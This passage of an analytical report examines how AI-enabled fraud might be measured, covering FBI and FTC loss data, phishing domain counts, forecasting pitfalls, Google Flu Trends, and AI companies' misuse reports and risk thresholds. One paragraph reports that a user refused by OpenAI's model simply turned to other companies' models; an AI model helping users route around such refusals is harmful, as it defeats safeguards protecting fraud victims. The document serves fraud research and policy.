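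The FBI's AI label probably includes some frauds that didn't use AI and misses some that did. Investment fraud accounts for 71 percent of the AI-labelled losses, and some of those schemes may have advertised AI without using it. A fake trading site that promises returns from an "AI robot" would get the label even if a person had written every word. The FTC has sued companies for exaggerating what their AI products could earn for customers, so this sales pitch is common enough to matter.

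Complaints may also undercount AI-enabled fraud, because victims may not recognise a cloned voice or a chatbot. AI-related investment losses came to $632 million, while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion. The FBI says this gap shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That follows only if AI was involved in many of the cases not labelled as AI-related, which complaints cannot establish.

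The FBI's table of AI-related complaints by crime type is also incomplete. It adds up to about 13,500 complaints, and the report does not explain the other 8,900 or so. Only 803 of the classified complaints are phishing.

Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The group multiplied the FBI's figure of $893 million by 7.1 to account for under-reporting. Even if 7.1 is right for victims who never complained, it does not correct for people who complained without noticing AI, or for those who fell for an AI-themed scheme that didn't use AI. The FBI's AI label will also be a poor guide to trends, because people will mention AI more often as they hear more about it.

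### Testing whether domain counts come first

Any two series that rise steadily will look related. The FBI's six annual totals have a correlation of 0.99 with the calendar year, where 1 is a perfect match. They would correlate almost as well with the sales of any product that became steadily more popular. Researchers therefore compare changes from one period to the next to see whether an unusually large rise in domains tends to come before an unusually large rise in losses.

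The FBI's figures yield only five annual changes, and with five pairs of values a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Quarterly data are better because they provide more pairs. Consumer Sentinel's fraud reports go back to the start of 2020, so they will cover 30 quarters by the end of June 2027.

Researchers would correlate each quarter's change in domains with the change in losses in the same quarter, then with the change one quarter later, two quarters later and so on. With 30 pairs, two unrelated series would produce a correlation between −0.36 and +0.36 (±1.96 ÷ √30) about 95 percent of the time, so a correlation in that range cannot be distinguished from chance.

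A real relationship can also produce a correlation inside the band and be missed. The table shows the chance of detecting a true correlation of a given size with 30 quarters of data, and how many quarters are needed for an 80 percent chance.

| True correlation | Chance that 30 quarters reveal it | Quarters needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 194 (about 48 years) |
| 0.3 | 36% | 85 (about 21 years) |
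| 0.4 | 60% | 47 (about 12 years) |
| 0.5 | 81% | 29 (about 7 years) |

Domain counts and losses are both so noisy that a true correlation of 0.5 would be surprising. Monthly data would give 90 points over the same period and narrow the band to about ±0.21, but neighbouring months resemble each other, so they would contain less information than 90 independent observations would.

Trying several delays makes a false discovery more likely. A researcher who tests delays of zero to four quarters has about a 23 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" correlation between two unrelated series. With three phishing series, the chance is about 54 percent, if the tests are independent. One remedy is to pick the series and the delay using the first 15 quarters and test that choice on the other 15, but with only 15 quarters, a correlation must fall outside about ±0.51 to be significant.

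A more practical test is whether the domain count improves a forecast. Researchers first forecast each quarter's losses from past losses alone, then with the domain count added, and compare the errors on quarters not used to build either model. A hypothetical result might look like this.

| Quarter | Actual losses | Forecast from past losses | Forecast with domain count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.0 billion | $3.8 billion | $3.9 billion |
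| 2 | $4.1 billion | $4.1 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 3 | $4.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 4 | $4.7 billion | $4.7 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Average error | | $0.15 billion | $0.23 billion |

Using the domain count made the forecast much more accurate in the third quarter, when losses jumped, but less accurate over the whole year. A company selling the data could truthfully advertise only the third-quarter result.

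A fair test would also have to use the blocklists as they stood on the day of each forecast, because blocklists keep adding older domains. A researcher who runs the test years later with the updated lists gives the model information that no forecaster had at the time.

Losses reported to the FBI have risen every year since 2020, so an alarm that predicted only a rise would never have been false. For a count of false alarms to be meaningful, the alarm has to predict something that does not always happen, such as faster growth than the year before. Growth in the FBI's total sped up only once in that period, from 21 percent in 2023 to 33 percent in 2024, so the annual data contain one event to predict. Alarms would be frequent, because APWG's quarterly count rose by 10 percent or more in three of the five quarters to June 2026, even though its total for the first half of that year was lower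 than a year earlier.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, was an attempt to replace slow official figures with fast internet data. It went wrong even though the official figures were good. It used the number of people searching for certain terms to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness, and published its estimates about two weeks before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its own count.

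The political scientist David Lazer and colleagues examined the record of Google Flu Trends in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014). Google's engineers had compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points and kept the 45 that fitted best. With so many candidates, some terms were bound to match by chance, just as a researcher who tries many delays between infrastructure counts and fraud losses will find one that fits by chance. The system missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season. Later it overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Lazer and colleagues suspected that changes to Google's search engine, such as suggesting further searches to people who looked up symptoms, had increased flu-related searches without any increase in flu.

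A forecast based on the CDC's two-week-old figures had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's estimates. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the search data did add useful information when they were repeatedly corrected against the official count.

Shorter certificate lifetimes and longer blocklist retention could inflate a domain count in the same way, with no change in fraud. These errors would be harder to correct, though. The CDC's weekly figures exposed the errors in Google's flu estimates within a couple of seasons, whereas fraud losses arrive late and the way they are reported changes over time. If a domain count and a complaint total diverged for two years, nobody could be sure which was wrong.

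### Fraud that needs no scam website

A domain count also misses fraud that happens elsewhere. In 2025, victims who told the FTC how scammers had reached them named text messages most often, but scammers who used social media took the most money, over $2 billion in fiscal year 2025. The spring issue of the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) shows that reported losses to social media scams were eight times the 2020 level. Total reported losses grew a little over fivefold.

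Some large frauds leave no trace on the web. In gold courier scams, criminals posing as technical support staff or government officials persuade victims to hand cash or precious metals to a messenger. The FBI received only about 725 complaints about these scams in 2025, but the losses came to $311.8 million, nearly one and a half times all reported phishing losses.

Business email compromise, which cost victims more than $3 billion, appears only partly in infrastructure records. The fraudster may register a domain resembling a supplier's and use it only to send email, with no website. That domain appears in the registry's zone file, but a detector like ReDence, which discards domains without a working site, would drop it. APWG reports that the security company Fortra saw 88 percent more attempts to obtain wire transfers through business email compromise in the second quarter of 2026 than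 in the first. Much of the rise came from one gang, Scripted Sparrow, which sends companies fake invoices for executive coaching.

The same APWG report contains the figures that people most often cite as evidence that fraud is moving away from email. Crane Authentication found that text-message phishing rose by 40 percent between the first and second quarters, and voice-call phishing by 20 percent. A scam text usually contains a link, so more texts should eventually add more domains to the infrastructure data, as the toll scams did, but a phone call may leave no record outside the phone network.

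ZeroFox, another APWG member, found that threats in advertising on Meta's platforms rose by 571 percent in the same quarter. APWG warns that this is a growth rate, not a count. An increase from 100 malicious advertisements to 671 would give the same percentage as an increase from 10,000 to 67,100. ZeroFox monitors social media for its customers, so the figure could also rise if a few heavily impersonated companies signed up. Its list of social media threats includes pirated films and unauthorised use of logos, and conventional phishing makes up only 3.5 percent of the total.

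Even with these reservations, the direction agrees with the FTC's loss data. If scammers find victims through advertisements and then talk to them on a messaging app, they may need only one website for hundreds of victims, or none at all. Domain counts could then fall while losses rose, and an official who relied on the counts would conclude that fraud was declining. The records that would reveal such fraud belong to advertising platforms, phone companies and messaging services. The Consumer Federation of America cites reporting by *The New York Times* that scammers ran more than 150,000 political advertisements on Meta's platforms over seven years, some with deepfakes.

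### Isolating the effect of AI

Even if domain counts reliably rose before losses did, that would not show whether AI was responsible, because discounts on domain registration and rented phishing kits can cause the same rise. To isolate AI's effect, researchers need to compare a group of scams that AI changed with a group that it did not.

One possible comparison is between languages. Scammers who could already write good English gained little from a chatbot's help with grammar, but those targeting speakers of Danish or Finnish may have gained a great deal. A hypothetical comparison before and after capable chatbots appeared might give these counts.

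| Language of the scam page | Sites before | Sites after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,000 | 1,500 | 50% |
| Danish | 100 | 240 | 140% |

If Danish scams had grown at the English rate, there would be 150 of them, so the other 90 may exist because of AI. This assumes that without AI, scams in both languages would have grown at the same rate. Researchers can partly check that assumption by making the same comparison for the years before ChatGPT's release. If Danish scams were already growing faster then, this method can't attribute the extra sites to AI.

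It can also fail in ways that the earlier years would not reveal. A kit developer might add Danish templates in 2024, or a blocklist provider might raise the Danish count by starting to use a language model that detects more Danish scams. Registration records also do not give a page's language. The .dk ending is a poor substitute because its identity checks give fraudsters who target Danes a reason to buy a .top name instead.

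Phishing kits rarely covered small organisations, so these offer a similar comparison. APWG counted 941 imitated brands in the second quarter of 2026, and half were attacked five times or fewer. Crane Authentication reports attacks on many organisations that had never been phished before. APWG says phishers are also making templates for these targets, so AI is not the only possible explanation for the attacks.

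Researchers could also study what happens when criminals lose access to a tool, for example when an AI website builder tightens its filters at the end of a month.

| Location of phishing pages | Month before | Month after |
|---|---|---|
| The builder with the new filters | 400 | 100 |
| Other website builders | 600 | 750 |
| Criminals' own domains | 5,000 | 5,090 |
| Total | 6,000 | 5,940 |

The builder could truthfully announce a 75 percent reduction in abuse, but 240 of the 300 pages it lost reappeared elsewhere. Only the other 60, or 1 percent of the total, depended on that builder. APWG's count rose by 34 percent between May and June 2026, so a 1 percent change would be impossible to see in one month's figures.

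Criminals seem to switch tools when one doesn't work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Intelligence Report Identifies New Tactics in AI-Enhanced Scams* summarises a February 2026 report in which OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who tried to plan covert influence operations with its model. When the model refused a request, that user and others turned to other companies' models. The case involved propaganda rather than fraud, but scammers can turn to the same alternatives.

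AI companies' records of banned accounts are a third source of evidence. Any of these companies could match its records with scam sites, as Google could for Gemini. If users of a company's banned accounts had requested pages that matched 300 out of 10,000 known scam domains, at least 3 percent of those domains would involve AI. The true share would be higher, because other criminals use other models or avoid detection. The dates of the requests would also show how long before registering a domain the fraudster started work, which no public record shows. If the gap were often several days, the AI company could warn the impersonated bank before the domain existed.

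Companies could also use the timing of bans to estimate how much fraud depends on their models. They would compare the number of sites each fraudster opened before and after a ban with the number opened by fraudsters they had not yet caught. The comparison would be biased if companies catch the most careless or most active criminals first. Matching would not require companies to share their customers' conversations, since they could publish only the domains. The FBI has already published lists of domains for FUNNULL and for LabHost, another rented phishing service.

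### AI companies' reports and risk thresholds

So far, AI companies have published mainly case studies of misuse. In the February report, OpenAI described a network of accounts in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. The group typed prompts into ChatGPT by hand and ran an automated chatbot to talk to targets. OpenAI concluded that across its cases, AI-written content did not appear to decide whether a campaign succeeded, and that targeted advertising and popular social media accounts mattered more.

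OpenAI benefits if people believe its product makes little difference, so outside researchers should test that conclusion before relying on it. The conclusion is consistent with the FTC's finding that social media is the costliest means of contact, but it concerns only how persuasive AI-written material is. Even if AI made no campaign more convincing, it could still let one group run ten campaigns at once.

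Case studies do not show the rate of fraud. A company that described five fraud networks in one report and ten in the next might have faced twice as much fraud, hired more investigators or chosen to write up more cases. To be useful alongside domain counts, the reports would need to include the number of accounts banned for fraud in each period, the rule for banning them and the size of the user base.

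AI companies also set thresholds, levels of capability or risk at which they promise stronger safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds that companies had published by January 2026. Nearly all concern hacking, such as finding unknown software flaws. Of those listed, only Meta's addresses fraud. It covers a model that could run long scams, from first contact to moving the money, for much less than criminals pay for such services on the black market.

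Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that companies rely too much on tests of what a model can do and too little on evidence of harm. They propose using Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each one depends on the variables that lead to it. New evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others. The researchers use phishing as a case study but do not propose a specific threshold.

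A simplified example shows how domain counts could enter such a network. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new AI model has greatly helped phishers this quarter. The number of phishing domains then jumps. The analyst estimates that a jump has a 60 percent chance of happening if the model helped and a 30 percent chance if it did not, since discounts and blocklist changes also cause jumps. The probability that the model helped becomes:

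*(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.12 ÷ 0.36 = 33%*

The analyst then learns that a large blocklist had started keeping its entries longer, which would have made a jump 95 percent likely with or without the new model. The jump is therefore no longer evidence for either explanation, and the probability falls back to 20 percent, whereas an alarm based only on the domain count would have stayed on.

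The method depends on the accuracy of its two probabilities, 60 and 30 percent. Jackson and colleagues suggest estimating such probabilities from benchmarks, red-teaming (in which testers act as attackers) and other evaluations. These can show that a model can write a convincing bank page in Danish, but not how often phishing surges when criminals get such a model or how often it surges anyway. Those frequencies have to come from past surges whose causes are known, and so far there are very few.
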